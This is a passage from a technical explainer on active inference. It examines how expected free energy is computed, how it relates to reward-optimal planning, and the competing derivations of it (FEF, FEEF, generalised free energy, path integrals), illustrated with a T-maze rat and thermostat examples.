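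where $b_o$ is the belief the agent would hold after observing $o$. The definition is recursive, because the score of an action now contains the scores of the actions that could follow. At the horizon, the second term disappears. This is the calculation that gave −2.29 for visiting the cue first. In that case $b_o$ is certainty about one side or the other, and the minimum selects the correct arm each time. Some versions average over the later actions with a softmax instead of taking the minimum.

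The improvement requires more computation. Even with fixed plans, choosing among four actions at each of ten steps gives $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible plans. Paul, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *On Efficient Computation in Active Inference*, put the number at 35 trillion for eight actions over 15 steps. Sophisticated inference also has to branch on what the agent might encounter, so with a hundred hidden states, Paul and colleagues estimate that the same problem would take about $3.5 \times 10^{43}$ calculations.

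One remedy is to prune the tree. The agent stops exploring a branch when the probability of the action that leads into it falls below a threshold, such as 1/16. This makes the search feasible in small problems, but Paul and colleagues point out that the agent may miss a preferred outcome deeper in a branch it has cut. This is a particular risk when the branch begins with an action that looks poor at first, such as entering an empty passage.

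### Planning backwards

Paul and colleagues' own remedy is *dynamic programming*, which solves the last step first and works back to the present. At the step before the horizon, the agent computes the EFE of every action in every situation it could be in and stores the results in a table. One step earlier, it needs only the EFE of the immediate move plus the stored values for the situations that could follow, so it never searches the same future twice. The amount of computation grows linearly with the number of steps instead of exponentially, and Paul and colleagues report that it is also linear in the numbers of states and actions. They tested the method in grid worlds, simple navigation tasks on a board of squares.

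The difficulty is deciding what counts as a situation. In a fully observed task, it is the state of the world, and a table with one row per state is enough. The cue is valuable because it changes the rat's beliefs, so a table for the maze needs rows for combinations of location and belief. The simplified maze has only three beliefs outside the arms: that the reward is equally likely to be on either side, that it is on the left, and that it is on the right. Realistic tasks have far more, and the table soon becomes unmanageable too. Paul and colleagues avoid this by indexing their table by the current observation. This works in the original maze, where the rat still has the cue in view when it chooses an arm. If the rat first had to walk back through an unmarked passage, its observation there would be the same whichever side the cue had indicated, so its choice would have to depend on memory.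 Paul and colleagues also derive the method for the risk term alone, and say that ambiguity can be added.

How far ahead an agent has to plan also depends on its preferences. In one of Paul and colleagues' grids, the shortest route to the goal takes eight moves. An agent that prefers only the goal square has to plan all eight, because no shorter plan leads to anything it prefers. If it also prefers squares nearer the goal to those farther away, planning four moves ahead is enough. Paul and colleagues let the agent learn such graded preferences from experience, with a rule borrowed from control theory that passes some of the desirability of each observation back to the one before it. The learned preferences then provide some of the information that a longer search would have found. Designers can also reduce the search by using planners that pass messages through the model, which a later section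 covers.

A completed table is a policy. For the simplified maze with two moves, it could be written as "if the sides look equally likely, go to the cue; if the reward is on the left, go left; if it is on the right, go right". A rat that followed this rule would make the same choices as the closed-loop planner without comparing options when it acted. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) proves a related result for the standard scheme: a policy that maps beliefs to actions at each time step can achieve the same EFE as the best fixed plan. An agent can therefore score well on EFE without looking ahead when it chooses.

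### When the agent also maximises reward

The closed-loop planner that counted only preferred outcomes visited the cue, as the EFE planner did. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2023) worked out when the two kinds of agent must agree. Their standard is *Bellman optimality*. A policy meets it if no other policy has a higher expected total reward from any state at any time.

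To compare the two, they turn rewards into preferences with the formula

$$P(s \mid C) \propto \exp(\beta R(s)),$$

where $R(s)$ is the reward in state $s$ and $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent prefers rewarding states. They then let $\beta$ grow without limit. In the maze, this corresponds to raising the log preferences from ±2 to ±20, ±200 and so on. Information gain stays at 0.69 whatever the preferences, so its share of the score shrinks towards nothing and it can only break ties.

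In this limit, and provided the agent knows how its environment works and infers hidden states exactly, Da Costa and colleagues prove that the standard scheme is Bellman-optimal for a horizon of one step but not for longer ones. The plan with the lowest EFE has the highest expected reward of any fixed plan, but an agent following a fixed plan can't respond to what happens along the way. In the simplified maze, every fixed two-step plan has an expected preference of 0, compared with 1.6 for the policy of visiting the cue and following it. The standard scheme also adds up the probabilities of all the plans that begin with a given action, including plans the agent would abandon once it saw where they led.

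Sophisticated inference is Bellman-optimal over any finite horizon under the same conditions. In the limit, it becomes backward induction, a dynamic programming method. Da Costa and colleagues conclude that sophisticated inference will "vastly outperform" the standard scheme in most tasks where the aim is reward. They base this prediction on proofs about exact inference, and acknowledge that the published algorithm is generally approximate. In the original maze, the standard scheme does just as well, because replanning after the cue corrects its mistake.

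The result also removes Sajid and colleagues' contrast between maximising reward and matching a preference distribution, because in the limit the distribution gives all the probability to the most rewarding states. Da Costa and colleagues do not claim that agents should always be in the limit. They cite evidence that people explore and keep their options open as well as pursuing reward, and they consider which objective best describes human choices to be an empirical question.

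### What the information is worth

Wei takes EFE as given, with preferences of ordinary strength, and asks how much reward an agent loses by using it in a partially observed task. His benchmark is the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected reward available to any agent with the same observations. Its objective has no term for information, so it seeks information only when that is expected to lead to more reward later.

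He first separates information gain from the *value of information*, which he takes from the decision theorist Ronald Howard. The value of information is how much more reward an agent can expect if it will be able to use an observation than if it won't. In the simplified maze, the cue is worth $1.6 - 0 = 1.6$, and its information gain is 0.69 nats. If the rat cared twice as much about the reward, the cue would be worth 3.2, and if it did not care at all, the cue would be worth nothing. The information gain would be 0.69 nats in both cases, because it measures how much the rat learns about the side, regardless of how much the rat cares about the reward.

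Wei then considers an open-loop planner, which compares fixed plans, that counts only reward. It gives the cue no value because it plans as though it would never learn anything on the way. The standard EFE planner makes the same mistake about its future beliefs but adds a bonus for information. In Wei's account, this bonus makes up for some of the value that open-loop planning leaves out. This explains why a term that doesn't depend on the stakes can still improve an agent's choices about reward.

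He supports the account with upper limits on how much reward each planner can lose compared with the Bayes-optimal policy. Rewards in his setting continue indefinitely but count for less the later they come, which gives an effective horizon of $T$ steps. Slightly rearranged, the limits are

$$\text{loss without the bonus} \;\le\; T\varepsilon + K\,T(T-1)\,R_{\max}\,I,$$

$$\text{loss with the bonus} \;\le\; T\varepsilon + K\,T(T-1)\,R_{\max}\,I - K\,T\,I.$$

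Here $I$ is the average information gain per step under the Bayes-optimal policy and $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward. The error $\varepsilon$ reflects how poorly the planner in question rates the optimal policy's actions, and $K$ is larger the more the planners' behaviour differs. The bonus lowers the limit by $KTI$. With an effective horizon of ten steps and a largest reward of 2, this removes one eighteenth of the limit's information-dependent part.

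The improvement is modest, and it applies only to the upper limit on the loss. The actual loss may not be lower. The proof also assumes that every step under the policies being compared yields at least 2 nats of information. An observation can provide that much only if there are at least eight hidden states, so the assumption fails in the T-maze, where the rat can learn at most 0.69 nats. Wei calls his assumptions conservative, and notes that in many tasks the uncertainty disappears within a few steps, after which all three planners behave much alike. The result makes precise why the bonus should help, but it doesn't measure how much it helps in a typical task.

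The bonus has a different effect in sophisticated inference. A closed-loop planner already values the cue at 1.6 through the reward it leads to, and EFE adds another 0.69. In the simplified maze, this is harmless. But suppose the maze also contains a screen that shows one of eight equally likely symbols, drawn afresh at every step, and that the rat's model includes the symbol as a hidden state. Each look at the screen yields $\ln 8 = 2.08$ nats. For a rat that knows the reward is on the left, looking at the screen now has an EFE of −2.08 and the left arm has an EFE of −1.6, so the rat watches the screen. Because the symbol keeps changing, the rat will go on watching however far ahead it plans. The pattern Friston and colleagues described, in which information-seeking gives way to the pursuit of preferred outcomes, depends on the information running out.

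Wei solves this by strengthening the preferences. Multiplying the log preferences by a factor $\lambda$ has the same effect on choice as dividing the information bonus by $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1.5$, the left arm scores −2.4 and the rat leaves the screen. But the right value of $\lambda$ depends on how much there is to learn in the environment, which the designer may not know in advance. Wei concludes that an EFE agent will follow a Bayes-optimal policy for reward if $\lambda$ is suitable. He adds that a theorem by the statistician Abraham Wald might have led one to expect this, since for any choices and any reward function, there are some prior beliefs under which those choices are optimal. So if an EFE agent follows the reward-optimal policy after such tuning, that is weak evidence for EFE in particular.

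## The dispute over where expected free energy comes from

The rat in the maze behaves sensibly under EFE, but that doesn't explain why an agent that minimises free energy should use this score rather than another. Active inference papers have usually justified using EFE with an argument about self-consistency. Millidge and colleagues trace this argument to the 2015 paper on epistemic value and a 2019 paper by Parr and Friston, and describe it as a *reductio ad absurdum*, which assumes the opposite of a claim and derives a contradiction.

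### The self-consistency argument

1. Under the free energy principle, all of an agent's internal states change so as to minimise free energy, including the states that encode its beliefs about what it will do.

2. The agent has a prior over plans, and this prior influences which plan it carries out.

3. Suppose the prior favoured plans that lead to high free energy. The agent would tend to carry them out, so it would not be minimising free energy, which contradicts the principle.

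4. The only self-consistent prior is therefore one under which the agent expects to choose plans that lead to low free energy.

5. The argument takes the future free energy of a plan, averaged over predicted observations, to be EFE, and so gives plans with low EFE a high prior probability.

Someone could accept that an agent should judge plans by their future free energy and still deny that EFE measures it correctly. Most of the published dispute is about that measure, particularly whether information seeking follows from minimising free energy. Whether evaluating future actions follows from minimising free energy is a separate question. The argument doesn't answer it, because it assumes an agent that already has a prior over plans. It gives such an agent a reason to favour some plans, but it doesn't show why an agent should represent plans at all. The thermostat and the 2009 mountain car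 have no plans in their models, so they have no prior over plans that could be inconsistent.

Friston and colleagues wrote in 2025 that planning emerges by "placing priors over paths", which left open where those priors come from. In Bayesian inference, the modeller supplies the prior. Minimising VFE finds the beliefs that best fit a given model and the observations, but it doesn't choose the model. Suppose the rat's prior assigns a 90% probability to entering the left arm at once. Nothing the rat has observed at the centre favours one plan over another, so minimising VFE leaves the probability at 90%. The rat goes left, as it expected to, and the inference has worked correctly.

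A defender could reply that this rat will find no reward half the time, which is surprising given its preferences, and that the self-consistency argument is meant to rule out such priors. Self-consistency is a reasonable requirement for an agent's prior, but it is an additional one. It is also less strict than the standard scheme, because a prior that evolution had shaped to favour successful plans would meet it even if the agent never calculated EFE.

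Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, looked at what ordinary variational inference would give instead. The 2022 textbook updates beliefs about plans with the rule

$$Q(\pi) = \sigma\big(\ln P(\pi) - F(\pi) - G(\pi)\big),$$

where $F(\pi)$ scores a plan against past observations and $G(\pi)$ scores its future. Kenny derives a rule of the same form by approximating the joint distribution over plans, states and observations. In his version, the term for the future is a divergence between the states the agent expects overall and the states it would expect under that plan. A plan scores well when its predictions match the agent's general expectations. This term is not the standard EFE, and it gives no bonus for information.

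### The free energy of the future

Millidge and colleagues object to the last step of the self-consistency argument. They argue that any extension of VFE into the future should be a divergence between the agent's approximate posterior and its generative model, and should also be an upper bound on the surprise of future observations. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) repeats both conditions and argues that they are what make VFE useful.

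Their candidate, the *free energy of the future* (FEF), keeps the form of VFE and changes as little as possible. The beliefs now depend on a plan, the model contains the agent's preferences, and the agent averages over the observations it predicts:

$$\mathrm{FEF}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s\mid\pi)}\big[\ln Q(s \mid o,\pi) - \ln P(o,s \mid C)\big].$$

EFE differs from this in one place. It has $Q(s \mid \pi)$, the agent's belief before the observation, where FEF has $Q(s \mid o,\pi)$, the belief after it. Subtracting one from the other gives

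$$\mathrm{FEF}(\pi) - G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s\mid\pi)}\big[\ln Q(s \mid o,\pi) - \ln Q(s \mid \pi)\big],$$

and the right-hand side is the information gain. So EFE equals FEF minus information gain. Since VFE also uses the belief that the agent holds after an observation, Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information term doesn't come from variational inference and is in EFE "by construction".

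The two quantities also stand in different relations to surprise. Let $S(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}[\ln P(o \mid C)]$ be the expected surprise of a plan's outcomes, judged by the agent's preferences, and let $\varepsilon$ be the expected error of its approximate posterior. Then

$$\mathrm{FEF} = S + \varepsilon, \qquad G = S + \varepsilon - \text{information gain}.$$

The error is never negative, so FEF is always an upper bound on expected surprise. An agent that lowers FEF far enough must therefore lower expected surprise too. If the agent infers states exactly, EFE is a lower bound on it. In the simplified maze, going to the cue has an expected surprise of 0 and an EFE of −0.69, so the rat can lower its EFE by 0.69 without making its next outcome any less surprising.

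EFE is an upper bound only when the error is at least as large as the information gain. Millidge and colleagues expect this to be rare, because inference reduces the error while EFE agents look for information. They also consider the reply that information eventually runs out, which closes the gap and makes the early exploration worthwhile. They accept this as a practical argument for exploring. But reinforcement learning researchers give the same argument for adding exploration bonuses to reward, which EFE's advocates have claimed their theory makes unnecessary.

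### Does it discourage exploration?

Millidge and colleagues describe an agent that minimises FEF as one that pursues reward while exploring as little as possible. They base this on a split of FEF in which information gain has a plus sign:

$$\mathrm{FEF}(\pi) \approx -\mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s\mid\pi)}\big[\ln P(o \mid s,C)\big] + \text{information gain}.$$

Whether this apparent penalty on learning acts as one depends on how preferences are combined with the rest of the model. When Millidge and colleagues derive the usual split of EFE, they factorise the preference model as $P(o,s \mid C) = P(o \mid C)\,Q(s \mid o,\pi)$. If we use the same factorisation in FEF, the two posteriors cancel and only the expected surprise $S$ remains. The penalty disappears because the other term now contains the same information gain with the opposite sign. They derive the same result in an appendix, for agents whose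 posteriors are exact. Such an agent is indifferent to information. In the maze, visiting the cue, visiting an arm and waiting all have an FEF of 0.

The penalty is real if the preferences concern hidden states and the agent keeps its ordinary model of how states produce observations. FEF then becomes

$$\mathrm{FEF}(\pi) = D_{KL}\big[Q(s\mid\pi)\,\|\,P(s\mid C)\big] + H\big[Q(o\mid\pi)\big],$$

which is also what Kenny obtains when he works out the expected VFE without approximations. The entropy $H$ counts against any plan whose observations the agent can't predict. Suppose the rat likes being in the correct arm as much as it dislikes being in the wrong one, and is neutral about other places. The divergence is then the same for all its first moves. The cue could point either way and an arm could pay or not, so both have an entropy of 0.69, while waiting has an entropy of 0. This rat stays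 where it is.

An agent that doesn't value information for its own sake will still seek information it can use. A rat of this kind that plans in a closed loop makes the same choices as the earlier planner that counted only preferred outcomes, so it visits the cue if it looks two steps ahead. Millidge and colleagues scored each time step separately, and they suggest that optimal exploration probably requires a model that connects the steps. Their result is therefore evidence against information gain as a goal in itself, but an agent could still seek information as a means to preferred outcomes.

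### The free energy of the expected future

Millidge and colleagues wanted to keep the curiosity that EFE produces and give it a clearer basis. They start from the idea that an agent should make what it predicts resemble what it wants, and define the *free energy of the expected future* (FEEF) as the divergence between the two:

$$\mathrm{FEEF}(\pi) = D_{KL}\big[Q(o,s\mid\pi)\,\|\,P(o,s\mid C)\big].$$

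This score contains the same information gain as EFE but subtracts ambiguity, so it also favours states whose observations are hard to predict. The table gives all three scores for the simplified maze, with preferences over outcomes and exact inference. Lower scores are better. The two-step scores assume closed-loop planning.

| Score | Cue | Arm | Wait | Two steps, cue first | Two steps, arm first |
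|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFE | −0.69 | −0.37 | 0 | −2.29 | −0.51 |
| FEF | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.60 | 0 |
| FEEF | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 | −2.62 | −1.16 |

Under FEEF, a rat that plans one step ahead has no reason to prefer the cue to an arm. Entering an arm teaches it less about where the reward is, but the arm gets a bonus of 0.33 because its reward is unreliable, and this makes up the difference. The cue is better than an arm under all three scores once the rat plans two steps ahead.

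The bonus for unpredictability can also mislead an agent. Suppose the maze again contains the screen with eight random symbols, but the rat's model now treats them as noise with no hidden state behind them. The rat can learn nothing from the screen, so looking at it has an EFE of 0 but an FEEF of −2.08. A rat that knows the reward is on the left gives the left arm an FEEF of −1.93, so it watches the screen instead. Under EFE, the same rat would go left. Millidge and colleagues present the extra term as a further drive to explore and suggest FEEF as a "plug-in replacement" for EFE in many agents, but the two can disagree in cases as simple as this one.

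The main theoretical attraction of FEEF is that it becomes VFE once the observation has arrived, so an agent could use one quantity for both perception and planning. Millidge and colleagues say one could argue on these grounds that the free energy principle requires FEEF. But FEF also becomes VFE, because FEEF is FEF minus the entropy of the predicted observations, and that entropy is zero once the observation is known. Subtracting half or twice the entropy would give other scores that also become VFE. Agreement with VFE therefore doesn't determine how an agent should score the future, and Millidge and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that it remains open which quantity, if any, the principle requires.

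*Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020) extends FEEF to a distribution over plans by averaging the score over the plans and subtracting the distribution's entropy. Minimising the result gives the softmax rule, so the modeller no longer has to assume that rule in a prior. The same calculation works for EFE or any other score, so it doesn't help to choose between scores.

### Attempts to recover the information term

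In their 2019 paper, Parr and Friston proposed a *generalised free energy* that covers the present and the future with one formula. It treats future observations as hidden variables about which the agent holds beliefs, and adds preferences to the ordinary model as an extra factor. Up to a normalising constant, the version that Millidge and colleagues give becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s\mid\pi)}\big[\ln Q(o\mid\pi) + \ln Q(s\mid\pi) - \ln P(o\mid s) - \ln Q(s\mid\pi) - \ln P(o\mid C)\big]$$

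when the model's prior over future states is the agent's own prediction. The terms in $Q(s\mid\pi)$ cancel, and what remains is expected surprise minus information gain, which is EFE. On this reading, the rat's scores are again −0.69, −0.37 and 0.

The information gain in this apparent derivation comes from an approximation. The first two terms treat observations and states as independent in the agent's beliefs, although its model relates them. If we replace their sum with $\ln Q(o,s\mid\pi)$, which keeps the relation, the information gain disappears and the rat is indifferent again.

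Kenny finds a related problem in the derivation that survey papers usually give. It relies on two approximations. One equates the agent's belief about states after an observation with its belief before it, and the other replaces the model's joint distribution with the agent's posterior multiplied by the probability of the observation. If both held exactly, states and observations would be independent, and the rat would learn nothing from reading the cue. The derivation would then reward information gain where none was possible. Millidge and colleagues make the same criticism of a proof in Parr's 2019 doctoral thesis, which also treats the beliefs before and after an observation as equal.

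Another difficulty is that "expects" can mean either "predicts" or "prefers". In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024, revised 2026) examine the 2019 paper's use of one symbol for both the observations an agent predicts and those it prefers. They show that if the preference model has the same likelihood and posterior as the ordinary model, it must also have the same prior over states. Writing both posteriors with Bayes' rule and cancelling the likelihood shows that the two priors are proportional, and proportional probability distributions are equal. A sleeper whose heating had failed could then no longer predict a cold morning and prefer a warm one. Champion and colleagues add that recent work, including the 2022 textbook, avoids this mistake.

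The distinction also matters for information seeking. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) analyses a version of EFE without separate preferences, which equals the entropy of future observations minus information gain. It concludes that minimising this score maximises information gain if inference is exact and the plan fully determines the observations. But the agent learns nothing from an observation that the plan fully determines, so the entropy and the information gain are both zero. In the maze, this version gives 0 for the cue, 0.33 for an arm and 0 for waiting. The rat would avoid the arms but have no reason to choose the cue over waiting.

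### The unification problem

Authors have also used the name "expected free energy" for different formulas. Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, found that one paper from Friston's group defined it as ambiguity alone, while others added risk or a term for learning the model's parameters. Champion and colleagues ask whether the formulas in the 2022 textbook can all come from a single definition, and call this the *unification problem*. There are four of them:

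- risk over states plus ambiguity
- risk over observations plus ambiguity
- the split into information gain and preferred outcomes
- expected energy minus entropy, which favours preferred states while keeping a wide range of states within reach

To avoid mixing predictions with preferences, Champion and colleagues use a *forecast* distribution for what the agent predicts and a *target* distribution for what it wants. If both have the same likelihood, meaning that states produce observations in the same way in each, they prove that

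$$G_{\text{risk over observations}} = G_{\text{information gain}} \;\le\; G_{\text{risk over states}} = G_{\text{energy}}.$$

The subscripts identify the four formulas. The gap in the middle is the divergence Da Costa and colleagues had noted between two versions of the agent's later beliefs, one from the forecast and one from the target.

Using the risk-over-observations formula as the definition of expected free energy connects all four formulas, but Champion and colleagues report that nobody has derived this definition rigorously. The textbook's derivation leads instead to risk over states, and it assumes that the agent will reach its preferred distribution over states at some future time. Under that definition, the information-gain formula is only a lower bound on expected free energy, so minimising it doesn't guarantee that expected free energy falls.

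The difference affects the rat's first move. Under the preferences over states described earlier, its liking for the correct arm balances its dislike of the wrong one. Looking one step ahead, the rat therefore faces the same risk over states whichever move it makes, and the moves differ only in ambiguity, which is 0 for visiting the cue or waiting and 0.33 for entering an arm. The version of EFE that has a derivation thus gives the rat no reason to visit the cue rather than wait, although visiting the cue is the behaviour that made EFE attractive.

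Connecting the formulas also restricts what the agent can prefer. Champion and colleagues give an example with two states and two observations, where each state produces its own observation 60% of the time and the other 40%. The agent's preferred probability for either observation must then lie between 40% and 60%. No distribution over states can produce the first observation 80% of the time, because even an agent that was always in the first state would get it only 60% of the time. Solving the equations for 80% gives the two states "probabilities" of 2 and −1.

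The preferences used for the simplified maze break this rule too. With log preferences of +2 and −2, the rat wants rewards about 55 times as often as failures. The correct arm gives a reward 90% of the time, so no distribution over states can make rewards more than 9 times as common as failures. The rat can still plan well with these preferences, but no preferences over states are equivalent to them.

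In the 2026 revision by Champion and colleagues, the restriction applies when a model needs preferences over both states and observations, and it disappears if each state has its own observation that unambiguously identifies it. They accept that coherent active inference agents exist and can use either kind of preference. They consider preferences over states safer, but note that these are hard to specify when a neural network learns the states itself. Their result therefore mainly affects the theory, because an argument for one formula no longer automatically supports the others.

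### Other motivations, and the assumption they share

If the free energy principle doesn't single out EFE, an active inference agent could use a different objective. Biehl and colleagues had already shown how in 2018. They separated the 2015 model into the inference that predicts the consequences of actions, the function that scores those consequences, and the rule that selects an action. Other *intrinsic motivations*, objectives that don't depend on an external reward, can then replace EFE while the inference and action selection stay much the same.

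One possible replacement for EFE is *empowerment*, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it will sense later. A rat that maximised empowerment would stay out of both arms, since it can't leave an arm and nothing it does there makes a difference. It would never collect the reward unless its designer added a preference for the reward, which the framework allows. Biehl and colleagues showed that such replacements are possible and hoped that researchers would compare the resulting behaviour. Millidge and colleagues cite this work with approval and say that their own results don't count against using EFE as an objective.

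All these proposals start with an agent that predicts the results of alternative plans and scores them. FEF, FEEF, generalised free energy and empowerment are all scores of this kind, even though FEF removes the reward for information. Showing that one of them is the right score would settle what a planning agent should value, but it would not show that minimising VFE requires an agent to plan.

Kenny does not use EFE. His agent minimises a single divergence between its beliefs and its model, which equals VFE for past observations and extends to predictions of future states. He prefers this because the standard algorithm is guaranteed to reduce a divergence at every update, but not to reduce EFE under any definition. However, he posits this objective rather than deriving it from the free energy principle, which he thinks is too general to determine a precise formula. He also doubts that an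 organism could learn to act effectively without learning to predict the sensory consequences of its behaviour. That is a good reason for organisms to predict, but it rests on the usefulness of prediction, and an agent can predict what will happen without comparing alternatives.

Researchers who still want to derive EFE have taken two other routes. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) starts from the physics of systems that random fluctuations barely disturb. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* adds epistemic priors to the generative model, so that minimising VFE also rewards information gain.

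## The physics argument: particles that appear to plan

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* begins with a system whose states change partly at random, rather than an agent that has plans to score. It separates a thing within that system from its surroundings and works out which paths the thing is likely to take. If nothing random disturbs the thing's own states, the improbability of its path takes the form of EFE. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) reach the same result by a slightly different derivation and say that things of this kind appear to plan. The result seems to give a reason to expect EFE without first assuming a prior over plans, which the self-consistency argument didn't.

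### Particles and Markov blankets

Both papers use the word *particle* for anything with an inside and an outside, from a molecule to a person. They sort the states of the whole system into four groups:

- *External states* make up the surroundings. They have no direct effect on the particle's active or internal states.
- *Sensory states* carry influences inwards. Internal states have no direct effect on them.
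- *Active states* carry influences outwards.
- *Internal states* are the rest of the particle.

In a single cell, the internal states are those of the cell's contents, the sensory states are those of its surface membrane, and the active states include those of the protein filaments under the membrane that move the cell.

The sensory and active states together form the *Markov blanket*, which statistically separates the internal states from the external states. Given the full history of the blanket, the history of the internal states gives no further information about the history of the external states. Suppose the earlier thermostat stores the running total of its errors, and the heater's output depends on that total. The weather is external, the temperature reading is sensory, the heater's output is active and the running total is internal. Someone with a complete record of the readings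 and the heater's output would learn nothing more about the weather from the running total.

### Probable paths and inference

Each state $x$ in the system moves with a regular flow $f(x)$ plus random fluctuations. The *action* of a path is its negative log probability, so an improbable path has a high action. In one dimension, for a constant flow and up to a constant,

$$\mathcal{A} = -\ln P(\text{path}) = \int \frac{(\dot{x} - f)^2}{4\Gamma}\,dt,$$

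where $\dot{x}$ is the actual speed and $\Gamma$ measures the size of the fluctuations. Imagine a boat drifting on a steady current while gusts of wind push it about. Its most probable path, the *path of least action*, is the one on which it moves exactly with the current. If $\Gamma$ is 0.5, a path on which the boat goes one metre per minute faster than the current for ten minutes has an action of 5, which makes it about 150 times less probable. With a tenth of the noise the action is 50, and the path is practically impossible. As the fluctuations vanish, the boat always takes the path of least action.

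For each path of the blanket, there is a most likely internal path and a probability distribution over external paths. If each blanket path has a different most likely internal path, an observer can use the internal path to look up the distribution and call that distribution the particle's belief. An observer can read the outside temperature from the thermostat's settled output in the same way.

This belief is defined as the true conditional distribution, so the divergence term in the VFE is zero and the VFE equals the improbability of the particle's own path. The most likely internal path therefore minimises VFE.

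Ordinary variational inference is different because it reduces a divergence that starts above zero. Friston and colleagues recognise this and ask whether the talk of inference is just "teleological window-dressing". They reply that the equations for the most likely path match those of a Bayesian filter, an algorithm for tracking hidden quantities from a stream of noisy data. This match is a good reason to describe the motion as inference, but it doesn't show that the particle stores a probability distribution or calculates with one.

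### Where expected free energy appears

Let $s$ be the external path, $o$ the sensory path, and $a$ the path of the active and internal states together, which the papers call the *autonomous* path. For any system, the rules of probability give

$$-\ln P(a) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ln P(s\mid a) - \ln P(s,o)\big]}_{\text{same form as EFE}} + \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln P(a\mid s,o)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln P(o\mid s,a)\big],$$

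where each average is over the external and sensory paths that could accompany $a$. The first term matches the earlier formula for EFE, with $a$ in place of the plan and $P(s,o)$ in place of the agent's preferences. The second is the uncertainty about the autonomous path that remains for someone who knows what happened outside and what the particle sensed. The third is the remaining uncertainty about the sensory path for someone who knows the other two.

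Now suppose that fluctuations disturb the surroundings but not the particle. The particle then responds to the world in a fixed way, so the last two terms are zero and

$$-\ln P(a) = G(a).$$

(If the paths are continuous, the two terms fall without limit as the fluctuations shrink. *Path integrals* argues that they approach a common lower bound and cancel.)

For example, suppose one night in five is cold, and a sleeper always pulls up the blanket on cold nights and lies still on the others. Pulling up the blanket has a probability of 0.2, so its improbability is $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$. Its EFE is also $\ln 1 - \ln 0.2 = 1.61$, because the night is certainly cold if the sleeper pulls up the blanket, and cold nights have a probability of 0.2. Both values are 0.22 for lying still. If the sleeper instead pulled up the blanket on a random half of the cold nights, the improbability of pulling it up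 would rise to 2.30, but the EFE would stay at 1.61. Improbability and EFE are equal only when the sleeper's response has no randomness.

The argument derives EFE from how the sleeper already behaves. In the standard algorithm, the scores determine how probable each plan is. Here the probabilities come first, and $G$ is another way of writing them. A sleeper who threw the blanket off on every cold night would get the same two scores, 1.61 and 0.22, and would fit the theorem equally well. Once either sleeper feels cold, the next action is certain. Any remaining alternatives are different ways the world might turn out, and the theorem doesn't require the sleeper to consider them.

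The theorem also changes the meaning of preferences, because it represents them with $P(s,o)$, the probability of what happens to the particle, averaged over everything it might do. If the heating has failed and every course of action leads to a cold morning, a cold morning has probability 1 under $P(s,o)$, so the sleeper counts as preferring it. A planning agent needs preferences that can differ from its predictions, and a designer has to add these because the theorem doesn't provide them.

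The result also doesn't settle which score a planner should use. *Path integrals* acknowledges that a particle whose senses have no noise has no ambiguity. EFE differs from Millidge and colleagues' free energy of the expected future only by the ambiguity term, so the two scores are the same for such a particle. The paper explains that researchers keep the term in applications so that a simulated agent will seek out places where its observations are reliable. It suggests extending the result to noisy senses by counting the noise as a rapidly changing part of the surroundings. Under that treatment, a rat that watches a screen of random symbols gains 2.08 nats of information, even if there is nothing behind the symbols to learn about.

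The derivation answers one objection from Millidge and colleagues, that EFE, unlike VFE, is not an upper bound on surprise. Friston and colleagues agree that it isn't, but their argument doesn't need a bound, because EFE here is the improbability of the particle's own path.

### Kinds of particle

*Path integrals* sorts particles by three distinctions. The last one applies only to conservative particles.

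| Kind | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inert | has no active states | the interior of a black hole |
| Active | has active states | a crawling cell |
| Dissipative | random fluctuations disturb its own states | a molecule in a warm fluid |
| Conservative | is active, and its own fluctuations are negligible | an idealised thermostat |
| Ordinary | active states directly influence internal states | a thermostat whose heater output feeds back into its memory |
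| Strange | active states reach internal states only through the senses | a fish |

An inert particle might track its surroundings perfectly, but nobody outside could tell, because its internal states affect nothing outside it. Friston and colleagues call conservative particles *precise*, and regard people as examples. They consider the objection that neurons are noisy, and reply that the noise largely averages out over populations of thousands. This reply applies to a population's average activity, but it doesn't guarantee that a person would make the same choice twice in the same circumstances. An agent that draws its actions at random from a softmax, as some versions of the standard algorithm do, is not a precise particle.

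The internal states of a strange particle receive no direct signal from its active states. They register an action only when it changes what the particle senses, as they would an external event. To an observer, the particle's own action is therefore another hidden cause of its sensations, and its internal states encode a belief about external and active paths together. In this sense, the particle infers what it is doing. *Path integrals* describes a fish that appears to search for food. On this reading, the fish believes that the water carries it to food, and its movements make the belief come true. The paper adds that a fish could still learn to connect its internal signals with their effects, and so become aware of its control.

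The paper presents this as a step from control to planning. The internal states of a strange particle minimise a *generalised free energy*, which includes EFE as a prior over the particle's actions. The active states still follow the gradient of VFE, as in any conservative particle.

The condition is also easy to meet. The thermostat with a memory is a strange particle, because it updates its running total from temperature readings alone and the heater affects that total only by warming the room. Engineers often improve such controllers by stopping the total from growing while the heater is at full power. If they do this by feeding the heater's actual output directly into the memory, the improved thermostat is only an ordinary particle. The typology therefore doesn't rank things by foresight. *Path integrals* calls a thermostat's sentience weak and relates foresight to how far into the future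 a particle's model extends. It deliberately leaves that length vague, so the definition of a strange particle doesn't include the feature most relevant to planning.

### Description or mechanism

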